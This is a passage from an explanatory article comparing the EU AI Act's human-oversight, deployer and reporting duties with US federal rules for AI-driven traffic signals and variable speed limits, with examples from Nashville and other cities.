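- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state

For a signal controller, the safe state would normally be a stored timing plan, because switching the lamps off would create a new danger.

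Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for human oversight that is "appropriate and proportionate", so it does not require a person to approve every speed limit in a fast system like Nashville's. Operators in Nashville can lower limits but cannot raise them. A European authority using the same design would have to argue that this restriction is proportionate, or let operators take a faulty gantry out of automatic control.

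The requirement on automation bias is weak. A provider could warn about it in the manual and a traffic centre could cover it in an hour's training, without anyone measuring whether operators catch bad recommendations.

### What the road authority must do

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A night-shift operator who needs a manager's permission to switch off a controller probably lacks the necessary authority.

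Where the authority controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. For traffic signals, complying with this duty includes maintaining the detectors. The authority must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system appears dangerous, the authority must suspend its use and alert the provider and the supervisor.

It must also report serious incidents, including deaths, serious injuries and any "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Because the disruption must be irreversible, a failure like Montgomery County's in 2009 might not qualify, since the county got its signals working again.

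The public will learn less about these systems than about most others in Annex III. Member states register them nationally instead of in the EU's public database. Deployers do not have to assess their effects on fundamental rights, and the Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions does not apply. Residents who want to know why a signal keeps them waiting would have to rely on national transparency law.

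### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act for traffic control. US rules mostly apply to the signals and signs, whatever software runs them. The *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the national standard for public roads, governs what drivers see, and state specifications cover equipment such as California's independent flashers. These rules can be specific, such as the 10 mph step between speed signs that Nashville's software enforces.

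Intelligent transport projects that use federal highway funds also need a systems engineering analysis covering the system's requirements, the alternatives, test procedures and the resources to operate it. Grant programmes can also require an evaluation, and Tennessee produced the final report on its speed-limit system under one such programme. Many other conditions, including access to logs, depend on the purchase contract.

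U.S. federal guidance from 2025 and 2026 adds few binding requirements for cities. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, monitor it and provide human oversight. The memorandum covers the agencies' own systems, but state and local governments run most traffic signals. The U.S. Department of Transportation's 2026 summaries of projects in San Anselmo, Nashville and elsewhere report benefits and costs but impose no requirements.

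The AI Act requires evidence of how a learned policy behaves, but it leaves the limits on that behaviour to the provider and to standards that are mostly unfinished. American rules set firm limits that an engineer can check, though they require little evidence about how a learned policy behaves within them. An American city could already copy Article 14's list of human oversight measures into a contract, and a European city could add its own maximum wait at red.
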